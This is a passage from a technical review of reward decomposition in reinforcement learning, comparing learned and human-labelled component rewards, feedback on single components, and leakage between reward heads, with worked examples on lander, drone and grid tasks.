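α_i = 10 exp(−2U_i(π_i)) / Σ_k exp(−2U_k(π_k))

The component whose own policy collects the least of it gets the most weight. With this weighting, a decomposition that gives all the reward to one head scores about 0 at best in the drone task. The weighting also favours equal shares, so the useless half-and-half split scores higher than the designer's components.

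As a further safeguard, they trained four decompositions for each experiment and kept the one with the highest score. This makes sense for the grid, where the score dropped in the failed runs. It does not help when the preference itself is wrong, as with the drone, where picking the highest-scoring of four runs would only make the split by pad more likely.

On the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest, Grimm and Singh trained 2, 3, 5 and 8 heads. They measured how concentrated each reward was in a single head, on a scale from 0 for equal shares to 1 for the whole reward, and the averages lay between 0.940 and 0.995. They also mapped where the player's character (in Assault, the player's laser) was on the screen when each head gave reward. The heads generally gave reward in different regions, and Grimm and Singh conclude that location matters a great deal to the decompositions. In the drone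 task too, the method tends to divide reward by place, while a designer would more likely divide it by kind of event.

The learned policies were still useful. In Seaquest and Assault, an agent that chose among them instead of joystick moves learned faster than an ordinary DQN, though its final score was lower. In modified versions of the games where only part of the screen gave rewards, it again learned faster, and its final score was about the same as the DQN's. The results for Pacman were less consistent.

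### Returns that favour different actions

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduces DRDRL, a method that needs no resets. It has value heads but no reward heads, and each value head predicts a probability distribution for the return of its component. DRDRL combines these into a distribution for the total return, which it trains on the total reward in the same way as Rainbow, a strong single-reward method for Atari games.

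DRDRL combines the distributions by convolution, which treats the component returns as independent. In the earlier example, where an agent collects a prize of either 15 or 10 with equal chance, convolution would predict a total of 0, 10, 15 or 25, each with a probability of 25%. MD3QN avoids this error, but it has to be given the components. Lin, Zhao and colleagues also tried a version of DRDRL that allows for dependence, and it performed worse.

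Fitting the total does not settle the split, so DRDRL adds a bonus for each pair of heads i and j:

J_ij = D_KL( Z(s,a_i) ‖ Z(s,a_j) )

Here a_i is the action with the highest expected return according to head i, Z(s,a) is the predicted distribution of the total return after action a, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The bonus is large when the heads have different best actions and those actions lead to very different predicted distributions of the total return. Training multiplies the bonuses by 0.0001 and subtracts them from the loss.

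Suppose the drone starts closer to pad A. Flying to A has the highest value under both the delivery head and the charging head, because the drone earns the same points sooner there. The two actions are identical, so the divergence is zero. If each head represents a pad instead, the best action is flying to A under one head and flying to B under the other, so the divergence is positive. The split by pad therefore scores higher under DRDRL too. DRDRL assumes that different components have different best actions, but many real components share one. For example, when a lander comes down too fast, braking is best for both the crash and landing components.

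The bonus also leaves many splits tied, because it depends only on which action each head values most highly. In the earlier example of braking or coasting, the crash and fuel differences were +3 and −1. Moving another point between the heads could make them +4 and −2. Braking would still have the higher value in one head and coasting in the other, so the bonus would be the same.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues compared DRDRL with Rainbow on six Atari games, using two or three heads and averaging three runs. DRDRL did significantly better. Its network was no larger, because Rainbow's 51 possible values for the return were divided among the heads. Removing the divergence bonus clearly changed the learning curves, so the bonus helps the agent learn even if the heads do not correspond to anything a person would name.

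Subtracting the discounted next return from the current one gives a component reward after training, R_i = Z_i − γZ_i'. The researchers call these rewards "arbitrary" and use them only for visualisation. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, one head accounted for most of the reward when the submarine surfaced to drop off divers and refill its oxygen, and the other when it shot sharks. An agent that followed only the shark head attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen. These examples fit the labels "rescue" and "sharks", but they also fit "near the surface" and "deep down".

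### Components that depend on few parts of the state

DRDRL derives component rewards from its own agent's values, so it can only do this for data from that agent's policy. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020) aimed to find component rewards for any state and action. Their method, RD², chooses a decomposition based on which inputs each reward head uses. It learns to restrict these inputs, which the designer did by hand in the previous section.

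One method defines each component's supporting sub-state as the set of state factors with the least information (lowest entropy) that predicts the component as well as the full state does. It defines the best decomposition as the one with the smallest total entropy over its sub-states, provided that no sub-state contains another. The table applies this to the grid with a monster and a treasure, where r is the total reward and f is any function of the agent's position.

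| Component 1 | Component 2 | Inputs of 1 | Inputs of 2 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/2 | r/2 | Everything | Everything | No |
| r | 0 | Everything | Nothing | No |
| r + f(agent) | −f(agent) | Everything | Agent | No |
| Monster + half of treasure | Half of treasure | Everything | Agent, treasure | No |
| Monster | Treasure | Agent, monster | Agent, treasure | Yes |

This rules out the obvious bad decompositions, but the 25 free dimensions from the previous section remain, because moving f(agent) between the monster and treasure components doesn't change which inputs either one uses. Lin, Yang and colleagues mention ties, but their only example is swapping the two components.

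In the trained version, each head i has a mask, a list of numbers m_i,l between 0 and 1 that multiply the features l of the state before the head receives them. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

1. The sum loss, (r − Σ_i R_i)², makes the components add up to the observed reward.
2. The compactness loss, Σ_i log Σ_l m_i,l, makes each mask small.
3. The diversity loss, −Σ_{i≠j} log Σ_l max(0, m_i,l − m_j,l), makes each mask let through something that the others block.

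The second and third losses are rough substitutes for entropies, which are slow to estimate. (An alternative diversity loss trains an extra network to predict one head's output from the other head's features, and favours masks that make this difficult.) The six features in the monster and treasure task are the coordinates of the three objects. With the correct masks, each head uses four features, including two that the other head does not use. The compactness loss is then 2 log 4 ≈ 2.77 and the diversity loss is −2 log 2 ≈ −1.39. If the masks are identical, the diversity loss is infinite because it contains the logarithm of zero.

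Only a mask value of exactly zero guarantees that a head cannot use a feature, because a network can multiply a number by 0.01 and later by 100. In the experiment, one head's mask had much larger values for the agent's position than the other's, but the researchers reasonably counted the position as an input to both.

### How RD² tells two kinds of zero apart

In that experiment, reaching the treasure earned 2 points and hitting the monster cost 2. Doing both at once gave a total of 0, the same as doing neither. RD² received the six coordinates, the action and the total. Its masks approached the correct ones, and the heads made these predictions:

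| Event | Total | Treasure head | Monster head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 2 | 1.85 | 0.13 |
| Monster only | −2 | −0.14 | −1.86 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Both | 0 | 1.92 | −1.84 |

Grimm and Singh's softmax would output 0 and 0 in both of the last two rows. RD² can distinguish those rows because of its masks. When the agent reaches the treasure without the monster there, the treasure head must output about 2 to fit the total. If the treasure head does not receive the monster's position, it must output the same number when the monster is there too, so the monster head must output −2 to fit a total of 0. As in the previous section, this works only if the training data include each event on its own.

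The individual heads are off by up to 0.16 points, but their sum is never off by more than 0.08 because the errors mostly cancel. These errors are small reallocations between heads, which the sum loss does not penalize. None of the three losses rules out shifting larger amounts of f(agent) between the heads either. The likely reason this did not happen is that networks tend to learn simple functions first, and a large f(agent) would add unnecessary complexity.

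RD² also gets the drone task wrong, because it assumes that different components depend on different inputs. Delivery and charging both depend on the positions of the drone and both pads, so RD²'s definition excludes that split. The definition allows the split by pad, in which one component depends on the drone and pad A and the other depends on the drone and pad B.

Even the lunar lander violates the condition that no component's sub-state is contained in another's. Its fuel penalty depends only on the action, so that component's sub-state is empty, and the empty set is contained in every other set. The trained version could avoid this by giving the fuel head features that its reward does not depend on, but that would defeat the purpose of the masks.

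The printed Atari examples are encouraging but imperfect. In UpNDown, the player earns 3 points for hitting a flag and 2 for jumping on a car. The flag head predicted 2.85 and 2.78 in two flag examples, and the car head predicted 1.68 and 1.98 in two car examples. In Gopher, the farmer earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. When the farmer caught a gopher, the gopher head predicted only about 0.6 and the hole head about 0.2, so roughly a quarter of the reward went to the wrong head.

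Lin, Yang and colleagues also trained agents on the learned components, using drQ's rule for the next action. These agents started slowly, while the component rewards were still noisy, and then learned faster than both DRDRL and Rainbow. Each learning curve averages three runs.

### Checking learned masks against the right ones

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach more stringently. Its R-Mask method also learns masks from the total reward. It aims for masked features that are sufficient to predict the reward, and for masks that each let through as little as possible and share little information. It also requires the features to ignore things that cannot cause reward. In Atari games the main example is the displayed score, which a network could use to read off the reward after the fact. The method alters each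 image using another frame without the score, and trains the features to stay the same.

The researchers compared R-Mask with Q-Mask, which receives the true component rewards, on a 4 × 4 version of the monster and treasure grid. They scored the masks by their distance from the correct ones and counted anything below 1 as good. Q-Mask averaged 0.507 (standard deviation 0.302) and R-Mask averaged 1.913 (standard deviation 1.133). R-Mask often let the treasure head use the monster's coordinates. RD²'s success on a very similar task may therefore depend on details of its losses or training, and other methods of this kind may not repeat it.

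R-Mask's predictions also show a clear reallocation for one state, in which the treasure is to the agent's right and the monster is to its left.

| Move | Treasure head | Monster head | Sum | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.288 | −0.290 | 1.998 | 2 |
| Down | 0.280 | −0.262 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Left | 0.287 | −2.189 | −1.902 | −2 |
| Up | 0.312 | −0.295 | 0.017 | 0 |

For every move, the treasure head is about 0.3 too high and the monster head is 0.2 to 0.3 too low. These errors are close to the constant that, as the previous section showed, can be shifted freely between components.

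In Gopher, Lu and colleagues also trained reward heads on the total reward without masks or added criteria. These heads attended to irrelevant things, such as a passing bird, or to nothing, while R-Mask's heads attended to the farmer, the gopher and the ground. Both versions learned from the same kind of reward, so this is fairly direct evidence that the added criteria determine which decomposition is learned.

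Ms. Pac-Man was harder. The masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike, which the researchers attribute to a dependence between the two, since Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating a pill. They say this violates the assumption that rewards add up, but the points still add up at every step. A more likely problem is that the two rewards tend to arrive in the same stretches of play, which makes it hard to tell from the data which objects each reward depends on.

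Stricter masks can also remove information that the agent needs. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent chose the same action with masked features as with the full state in 66% of cases when masks had to be small and distinct, compared with 88% without those requirements. In Gopher, the stricter masks did slightly better, at 85% against 80%.

### Newer methods start with more information

Recent work in control seems to have moved towards problems where the learner receives more than the summed reward. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, is given labelled reward terms, so it does not have to discover any components. It restricts which parts of the action each term's value head can use, and it can learn those restrictions from data.

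*LOD* (2025) discovers components from the rewards of several agents at once. It models N reward streams as weighted sums of K shared factors plus noise, with K smaller than N. A single agent has only one reward stream, so K would have to be 0 and the method could not find any components.

Outside control, *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward for a language-model agent's whole run among a fixed list of subtasks. The subtasks are named before training begins, as the components are when Kim and colleagues' system splits a reward function's code.

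### Attaching the labels

Training on the total reward alone does not label the heads. The criteria that Grimm and Singh, DRDRL and RD² use to choose a decomposition treat all heads alike, so reordering the heads does not change the score. Nine heads can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and a new training run may return the same components in a different order. DRDRL gives each head its own identifying input, which helps the heads become different but does not determine which component each one learns.

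The RD² paper contains an example. In its printed predictions for UpNDown, the first head is for cars and the second is for flags, but its description of what the heads attend to reverses them. Two different training runs would explain this, though the paper does not say so. An engineer who reused the labels from one run in the other would then swap cars and flags in every explanation.

People therefore attach the labels afterwards, by looking at what the heads do. Grimm and Singh drew maps of where each head gave reward, and Lin, Zhao and colleagues watched an agent follow one head at a time. Lu and colleagues checked by hand which of R-Mask's heads in Gopher was the gopher head. In the monster and treasure grid, they also sorted the masks by hand before averaging ten runs, so that mask 0 was always the one that attended more to the treasure. Some sorting is unavoidable, but it exaggerates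 how well the heads separated, because even random masks sorted this way would on average appear to include a treasure mask and a monster mask.

The designer also has to choose the number of heads. In the 5 × 5 grid, two, three and four heads all gave tidy-looking decompositions whose parts a person could have named. With three heads, "top", "bottom left" and "bottom right" describe the parts accurately, but the grouping is uneven because there are three heads for four corners.

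The label of a hand-written component comes before its formula, so one can check the formula against it. People label a learned head only after training, by choosing words that fit the cases at hand, so those cases cannot serve as evidence that the label is right.

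## What does feedback on single components add?

An engineer who asks people which of two flights used less fuel has chosen the label "fuel" before the head exists, and the answers are evidence about fuel in particular. Judgements of whole flights don't determine how the total reward is divided among the heads.

### Forms of component-level feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. Five forms of feedback matter most for single components.

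| Form | Example for the lander | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of one aspect | "This landing was a 6 out of 7 for gentleness" | The size of that component |
| Comparison on one aspect | "The first landing was gentler" | Differences in that component |
| Statement of which aspect matters | "I preferred the first flight because it was gentler" | The weights |
| Correction of one aspect | "Land more gently" | The weight of that aspect |
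| Report of component returns | Landing 100, crash 0, fuel −30 | How well a policy or reward formula works |

A simulator computes each component's return from existing formulas, so reporting these returns involves no human judgement. A program, usually a language model, then uses them to write a better policy or reward.

The form of the question limits what a head can learn. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) trains a penalty for side effects and adds it, with a fixed weight, to the robot's existing task reward. In one task, the penalty should be 5 for breaking a vase on a carpet and 10 on a hard floor. If people only approve or disapprove of actions, the method learns 10 for both, because it treats every disapproved action as severe. If they correct an action, it treats every action except the correction as severe, including harmless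 ones. Asking how bad each action was avoids the first error but takes people more effort. The method therefore weighs what it can learn from each of seven feedback formats against the effort required and the chance of getting an answer. It needed relatively few queries in simulation, where the simulated people never made mistakes.

### What comparisons on one component determine

Let G_i(A) be the sum of head i's predicted rewards over flight A. The usual model of a fallible judge is

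P(A is better than B on component i) = σ(β_i [G_i(A) − G_i(B)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function and β_i measures how consistently the judge compares this aspect. Training minimises

L_i = −Σ log σ(β_i [G_i(winner) − G_i(loser)])

over all comparisons on component i. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use this loss for single features of an object, with β_i set to 1. They combine it with the same kind of loss for whole objects:

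L = (1 − b) L_whole + b Σ_i L_i

Of the values of b that they tried, 0.5 worked best.

To see what the answers determine, suppose people judge A gentler than B with probability p. Solving the model for the difference gives

G_i(A) − G_i(B) = (1/β_i) log(p/(1 − p))

The data give p but not β_i, because doubling the head's rewards and halving β_i would predict the same answers. One can therefore set β_i to 1. A difference of one unit in the head's reward is then a difference that this judge gets right 73% of the time.

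The comparisons therefore determine differences in one head's return, in units of the judge's noise. They don't determine a constant added to every flight's return, or how the head spreads its reward over the steps of a flight, but they do stop reward from moving freely between heads. In the earlier example of braking or coasting, braking was 3 points better on the crash component under set A and 1 point worse under set B. With β_i = 1, about 95% of answers on that component would favour braking under set A, and about 27% under set B. A few dozen such answers would be enough to distinguish the two sets, which is impossible from totals alone.

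The unit depends on the judge's mistakes, so a judge who reads a fuel gauge and is always right reveals only the order of the flights, as with the noiseless preferences described earlier. The unit can also change when the questions change. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) estimated β for people comparing whole drives in a driving simulator. They estimated 1.6 when people only compared drives and 5.65 when people also named the feature behind their choice. If the true difference were 0.5, people would answer correctly 69% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second, so a learner that set β to 1 would infer a difference of 0.8 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. Basu and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may have been easier in the second case, because their algorithm picked drives that differed in few respects.

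### Why relative weights need trade-offs

The weights do not appear in L_i. Doubling the weight of fuel could change the best policy completely, but it would not change anyone's answer about which flight used less fuel. Unless the designer sets the weights, they have to come from judgements that involve several components at once:

P(A is better than B overall) = σ(Σ_i v_i [G_i(A) − G_i(B)])

Here v_i is the weight of one unit of head i. If A is better on every component, a consistent judge prefers A for any positive weights, so the preference gives no information about them. If the judge is noisy, the percentage of judgements that favour A gives some information, but very little when it is close to 100%.

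Trade-offs are much more informative. Suppose flight A is 1 unit better than flight B on gentleness and 2 units worse on fuel, and people choose each flight half the time. Then v_gentle × 1 = v_fuel × 2, so a unit of gentleness is worth twice as much as a unit of fuel. With n components, n − 1 independent trade-offs determine all the ratios between the components' values.

Asking people for their reasons is another way to obtain trade-offs. Basu and colleagues show people two drives and ask which feature was most responsible for their preference. They model the answer as

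P(feature f) = exp(β |θ_f| D_f) / Σ_i exp(β |θ_i| D_i)

where θ_f is the feature's weight and D_f is how much the drives differ in it. (The first printed version of the formula omits the bars around θ_f, so a strongly disliked feature would be the least likely answer. A later formula in the paper includes them.) If two flights differ by 4 units of fuel and 1 unit of gentleness, and someone names gentleness, its weight is probably more than four times that of fuel. This works only if the learner can already compute each feature, so it helps with the weights but not with learning the heads.

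A physical correction is harder to interpret, because pushing a robot's arm usually changes several features at once. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes a "one-at-a-time" rule that assumes the person meant to change a single feature. The robot works out which feature that most likely was and updates only its weight, so accidental changes to other features don't affect their weights. The person can correct a different feature a moment later. If the robot guesses wrong, it applies the whole correction to the wrong feature.

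### Component reports for policy search

Language models can also search for policies directly. *Privacy-Preserving Prompted Policy Search for Robotic Control* (Irshayyid, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more detailed feedback helps them do so. The model, gpt-oss-20b, proposes the numbers that define a simple linear controller, a simulator runs the controller, and the model receives the result and proposes new numbers. In the basic version the model receives only the total return, while in the detailed version it also receives either the return of each component or diagnostics, such as whether the task succeeded.

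The table gives the average return of the best controller over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. Ant and Humanoid are simulated walking robots, each tested with three sets of sensor readings.

| Environment | Extra feedback | Total only | With extra feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, fewest readings | Components | 942.75 (59.11) | 998.9 (37.5) |
| Ant, more readings | Components | 966.58 (48.61) | 996.15 (2.79) |
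| Ant, most readings | Components | 929.19 (61.73) | 993.76 (0.27) |
| Humanoid, fewest readings | Components | 448.2 (51.65) | 475.91 (72.61) |
| Humanoid, more readings | Components | 394.38 (90.88) | 387 (69.3) |
| Humanoid, most readings | Components | 307.38 (63.7) | 326.43 (87.67) |
| Highway driving | Components | 122.57 (24.25) | 151.46 (4.16) |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | Diagnostics | −77.6 (1.39) | −71.6 (0.4) |
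| CartPole (balancing a pole) | Diagnostics | 495 (10) | 495.2 (10) |
| FetchReachDense (robot arm) | Diagnostics | −0.6 (0.03) | −0.51 (0.05) |

The average rose in nine of the ten environments. Seven environments had component returns and the other three had only diagnostics, so the two kinds of feedback were never compared in the same environment and their effects cannot be separated. The average rose in six of the seven environments with component returns, but those seven cover only three tasks. The Humanoid differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the CartPole gain is negligible.

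In Ant, the component reports may have helped the language model find a controller that stands still, not one that walks. Ant's default settings give 1 point per step for staying at a normal height, for up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stands still scores close to 1,000. The best evidence for component returns comes from highway driving, where the average score rose by about 24% and scores varied much less between runs, although the basic prompt already described the structure of the reward.

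### Component reports for reward design

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, use component reports to improve the reward itself. Each run has five rounds:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions. Each must return its components separately as well as their total.
2. The system trains an agent on each reward function that runs, and scores the agent on the real task.
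3. For the best one, it lists the value of every component and the task score at several points during training.
4. GPT-4 reads this report and writes 16 new versions.

The task score shows how well a reward function works but not why. For example, if a component stays constant during training, the agent may be unable to influence it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Those figures are for the whole system, which also tries many candidates, so they do not measure what the component reports contribute. The scheduling method of Huang, Liang and colleagues, described earlier, also sends component returns to a language model, but mainly to choose weights.

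A component report can mislead if a label is wrong, as in an example printed in Eureka. In a task where a robot hand turns an object, GPT-4 added a term called "angular velocity penalty". The term is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above it, and the reward subtracts 0.2 times this amount. The penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.007 at 1.5. If a report shows that this penalty has fallen almost to zero, the object could be turning slowly or spinning very fast.

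### Does it help when people give the feedback?

Basu and colleagues asked 10 students two types of query about simulated drives, with 20 queries of each type. One type asked only which drive they preferred, and the other also asked which feature was responsible for their preference. The system learned a reward from each set of answers, and the students compared the resulting driving in 10 new situations. They chose the car trained with the additional question 74% of the time. Each query with that question collected two answers instead of one, so the experiment shows a gain per query but not necessarily per answer.

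In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) let people make remarks such as "move farther from the stove". They first train two networks, one that turns a robot's movement into a vector φ and one that turns a remark into a vector ψ. They train on pairs of movements, A and B, each with a sentence describing how B differs from A, using the loss −log σ(ψ·(φ_B − φ_A)). Adding a remark's ψ to a movement's φ then represents an imagined movement that follows the advice.

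The reward model learns from each remark that the imagined movement should score higher than the original and higher than the movements that other remarks would have produced. The second comparison reflects a trade-off between aspects, on the assumption that people mention the change that matters most to them. In simulation, using both comparisons worked better than using either alone.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 queries with remarks and 20 by choosing between two movements. Survey scores averaged 23.9% higher for remarks, and each query took 11.3% less time, including typing. Some of the time saved probably comes from watching one movement instead of two. Nine people found remarks time-efficient, compared with one for choosing, but eight found choosing convenient, compared with six for remarks. The system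 learns a single reward from φ and has no labelled heads, so this is evidence that remarks about one aspect help a robot learn the total reward, but it does not show that they make components faithful.

Peng and colleagues come closer to testing labelled heads, though with one-step choices rather than control. In their main task, people choose between two mushrooms that have six features, such as colour and smell, and say which features mattered. The learner assumes that the other features did not matter. It then creates new comparisons by swapping one or more of the unmentioned features between the mushrooms and keeping the same winner. If someone mentions two features and the mushrooms differ in the other four, this produces 2⁴ − 1 = 15 new comparisons.

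In a study with 36 participants, 12 for each type of query, combining feature comparisons with descriptions led to more accurate rewards than whole comparisons alone. The advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered. But swapping features is difficult in control. One cannot swap the fuel use of two flights and leave everything else unchanged, because burning fuel changes the speed.

### Choosing which component to ask about

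A designer who cannot collect every label has to choose the most useful ones. The evidence here comes from language models. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, train a reward model with ten heads, including helpfulness, correctness and safety. Each label records which of two answers is better on one of these concepts. The total reward is a weighted sum of the heads, with weights that depend on the prompt.

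Their best method picks the label with the highest expected information gain. This gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions from plausible versions of the model. (The paper prints the two terms in reverse order.) Suppose half of the versions give the first answer a 90% chance of being more helpful and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each version's prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. If every version gives 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero.

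Over five runs, this method improved the accuracy of the heads faster than picking labels at random. Choosing the labels with the highest predicted variance made little difference. Every method predicted overall preferences about equally well, which fits the earlier finding that many sets of components can have the same total. The additional labels made the heads match their names better but did not improve the total. GPT-4o produced all the concept labels, so the experiment measures agreement with GPT-4o, not with people.

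### Halo effects and different readings

People's judgement of one aspect often depends on their overall impression, which psychologists call the halo effect. This can distort feedback on single components. Suppose a judge who should compare flights on one component, G_i, actually compares them on G_i + hG, where G is the weighted total and h is the strength of the halo. There are two components, each with a weight of 1, and h = 0.5. Flight A is 10 units better than B on landing and 2 units worse on fuel, so its total is 8 units higher. The judge perceives a fuel difference of −2 + 0.5 × 8 = +2, and 88% of the time says that A did better on fuel.

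More labels from the same judge would not help, because each head would learn the halo more precisely. Checking the total would not reveal the problem either. If every component has the same halo, the learned heads add up to

Σ_i w_i (G_i + hG) = (1 + h Σ_i w_i) G

With positive weights, the learned total is the correct total on a different scale. Here the learned differences are 14 for landing and 2 for fuel, which add up to 16, twice the true difference of 8. The total ranks every pair of flights correctly, even though the fuel head has the wrong sign.

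One can look for a halo effect by showing people flights that used the same amount of fuel but differ in overall quality, and asking them to compare fuel use. An unbiased judge would choose each flight equally often. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, participants scored mushrooms with reward functions that the researchers gave them. Their answers did not depend on their own overall impressions, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a halo effect.

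People can also understand the same label differently. Suppose half of the judges take "gentle" to mean a low speed at touchdown and the other half take it to mean little bouncing. Flight A touches down more slowly than flight B but bounces more. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second call A gentler, the overall split is 50%, and the head learns that the two landings were equally gentle. The model treats a firm disagreement between two groups as uncertainty within each person. Separate questions about speed and bouncing would avoid this. Yang and colleagues' system has a related weakness. Its training used hand-written measures of speed and distance to match sentences with movements, so a user who means something else by "faster" may get the wrong correction.

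### Labelling cost and noisy ratings

Comparing two flights on each of the lander's nine components takes nine judgements, while an overall comparison takes one. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, people who compared every feature took longer, found the task harder and were more frustrated than people who only compared whole mushrooms. People who compared every feature and also described what mattered showed no significant increase in any of these measures. Since this group had more to do than the group that only compared features, the result may reflect differences between small groups more than an advantage of descriptions.

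Letting people skip difficult questions can improve the data. In one of Basu and colleagues' simulations, the probability that the learner assigned to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8 when people could answer "I don't know". But when the algorithm also chose its questions using predictions of who would skip, the probability fell to 0.23.

Some components may also have noisier ratings than others. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving such components less weight. Its method, ENCORE, is for language models, not control. A language model, Llama3-70B, rated answers on ten safety rules, and the researchers compared the entropy of each rule's ratings with how well the rule predicted which answer people preferred. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another, so rules with more evenly spread ratings predicted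 preferences less well. ENCORE therefore makes each weight proportional to exp(−H_k/2), where H_k is the entropy of rule k's ratings. It beat equal weights on a safety benchmark.

That rule would be risky for control, because entropy measures how much ratings vary between cases, not how unreliable they are. If flights differ a lot in fuel use, accurate fuel ratings have high entropy, so ENCORE would reduce their weight. If a judge gives every flight the same rating, those ratings have zero entropy and would get the largest weight, although they contain no information. Predicting overall preferences is also a poor test of a single label, since people can rate an aspect perfectly and care little about it. A designer can measure noise directly by showing the same judge the same flight twice and comparing the ratings.

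## How does one component's output come to carry another's meaning?

The halo effect introduces errors into the labels, but a head can also go wrong when every label is right. Suppose people accurately judge landings for fuel use and for gentleness, and also score each landing as a whole. A designer trains one head on each kind of label, and trains the sum of the two heads to match the overall scores. Those scores also reflect people's dislike of landings that miss the pad, which neither head is meant to represent. After training, the fuel head rates landings off the pad worse than landings on it, even if they burned no more fuel, because its output now includes part of that dislike.

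### What counts as leakage

The fuel head leaks only if its output varies with crashing among flights that burned the same amount of fuel. A correlation between the fuel and crash heads' outputs is not enough to show leakage, because the true components are correlated and two perfect heads would be correlated to the same degree.

A value head isn't leaking when it responds to things that affect its component later. For example, a fuel value head should respond to the distance from the pad, because that distance affects how much fuel will be used, but the same response in a fuel reward head would be leakage.

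### Four causes

A shared trunk makes leakage possible because the fuel head can use anything the trunk computes for the crash head. If the trunk has too few features to represent speed and tilt separately, a head that relies on speed also picks up some tilt. But sharing a trunk does not by itself make leakage useful, because if the fuel head trains only on accurate fuel labels, responding to crashes makes its predictions worse and training tends to remove the response.

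Training cannot separate two components that rise and fall together in the data. If the landings that burned a lot of fuel were exactly the slow ones, a fuel head can predict its labels perfectly from speed. Giving the labels more weight does not help, because speed predicts them as well as fuel use does. The error appears only when the agent learns a slow descent that burns little fuel.

A loss on the sum makes it more likely that one head's output will include part of another's component. When the predicted sum is too high, this loss pushes every head down, whichever head caused the error. If the gentleness head is too simple to represent bouncing correctly, the fuel head will partly compensate for its error. Training on both the labels and the sum is harmless in principle if the heads cover every component and can all be exact, because the correct heads then have zero loss on both.

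The fourth cause is that the objective includes something no head represents, such as the dislike of missing the pad. Correct heads then cannot add up to the total, so the two losses conflict however much data the designer collects.

### How much of a missing component each head absorbs

Let the true reward be a + b + c, with heads only for a and b. In a given state the heads output a + d_1 and b + d_2, where d_1 and d_2 are their departures from their labels. The sum of the heads misses the true reward by d_1 + d_2 − c, so training minimises

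λ(d_1² + d_2²) + (d_1 + d_2 − c)²

where λ is the weight of the labels relative to the total.

1. Setting the derivative with respect to d_1 to zero gives λd_1 + (d_1 + d_2 − c) = 0.
2. The equation for d_2 is the same with λd_2 in front, so d_1 = d_2 for any positive λ.
3. Substituting gives (λ + 2)d_1 = c, so each head absorbs c/(λ + 2).
4. The total still falls short by c − 2c/(λ + 2) = λc/(λ + 2).

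| λ | Share of c in each head | Share of c missing from the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 83% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 5% |

If the penalty for missing the pad is 6 points and λ is 1, each head is 2 points too low and the total is 2 points too high. With λ = 0.1, each head is about 2.9 points too low and the total is about 0.3 points too high. Lowering λ therefore makes the total more accurate but the heads less accurate.

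Adding heads spreads the error across them but doesn't remove it. With n heads, each absorbs c/(λ + n), so nine heads at λ = 1 each absorb 10% of c, or 90% in total. Heads whose labels have a lower weight absorb more. If the fuel labels have a weight of 1 and the gentleness labels a weight of 0.1, the fuel head absorbs 8% of c and the gentleness head 83%.

The derivation sets d_1 and d_2 separately in every state, which assumes that both heads receive the information that determines c. If only the fuel head receives information about where the lander came down, it absorbs 1/(λ + 1) of the variation in c, or half at λ = 1. If neither head receives it, the two can absorb only a constant share of c's average.

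It also assumes numerical labels. Comparison labels limit leakage unevenly, because the curvature of the logistic loss is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer. The curvature is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.02 for a pair that judges get right 98% of the time. Comparisons therefore do little to stop a head from exaggerating an obvious difference.

### Measurements in image classifiers

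Most measurements of leakage come from concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which are usually image classifiers. A CBM predicts concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", and then uses those predictions to predict a class, such as a bird's species. The concepts correspond to components and the class to the total. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of a concept loss and a class loss, as in the derivation above. However, most concepts are binary, and a CBM's final layer is usually learned, whereas a composite reward is often a fixed sum.

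Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two leakage scores. They use entropy, H, and mutual information, I, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity lowers the entropy of another. For concept i, with true value c_i and predicted value ĉ_i, and class y, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

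The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between two concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

In both scores, subtracting the true value removes the ordinary correlation.

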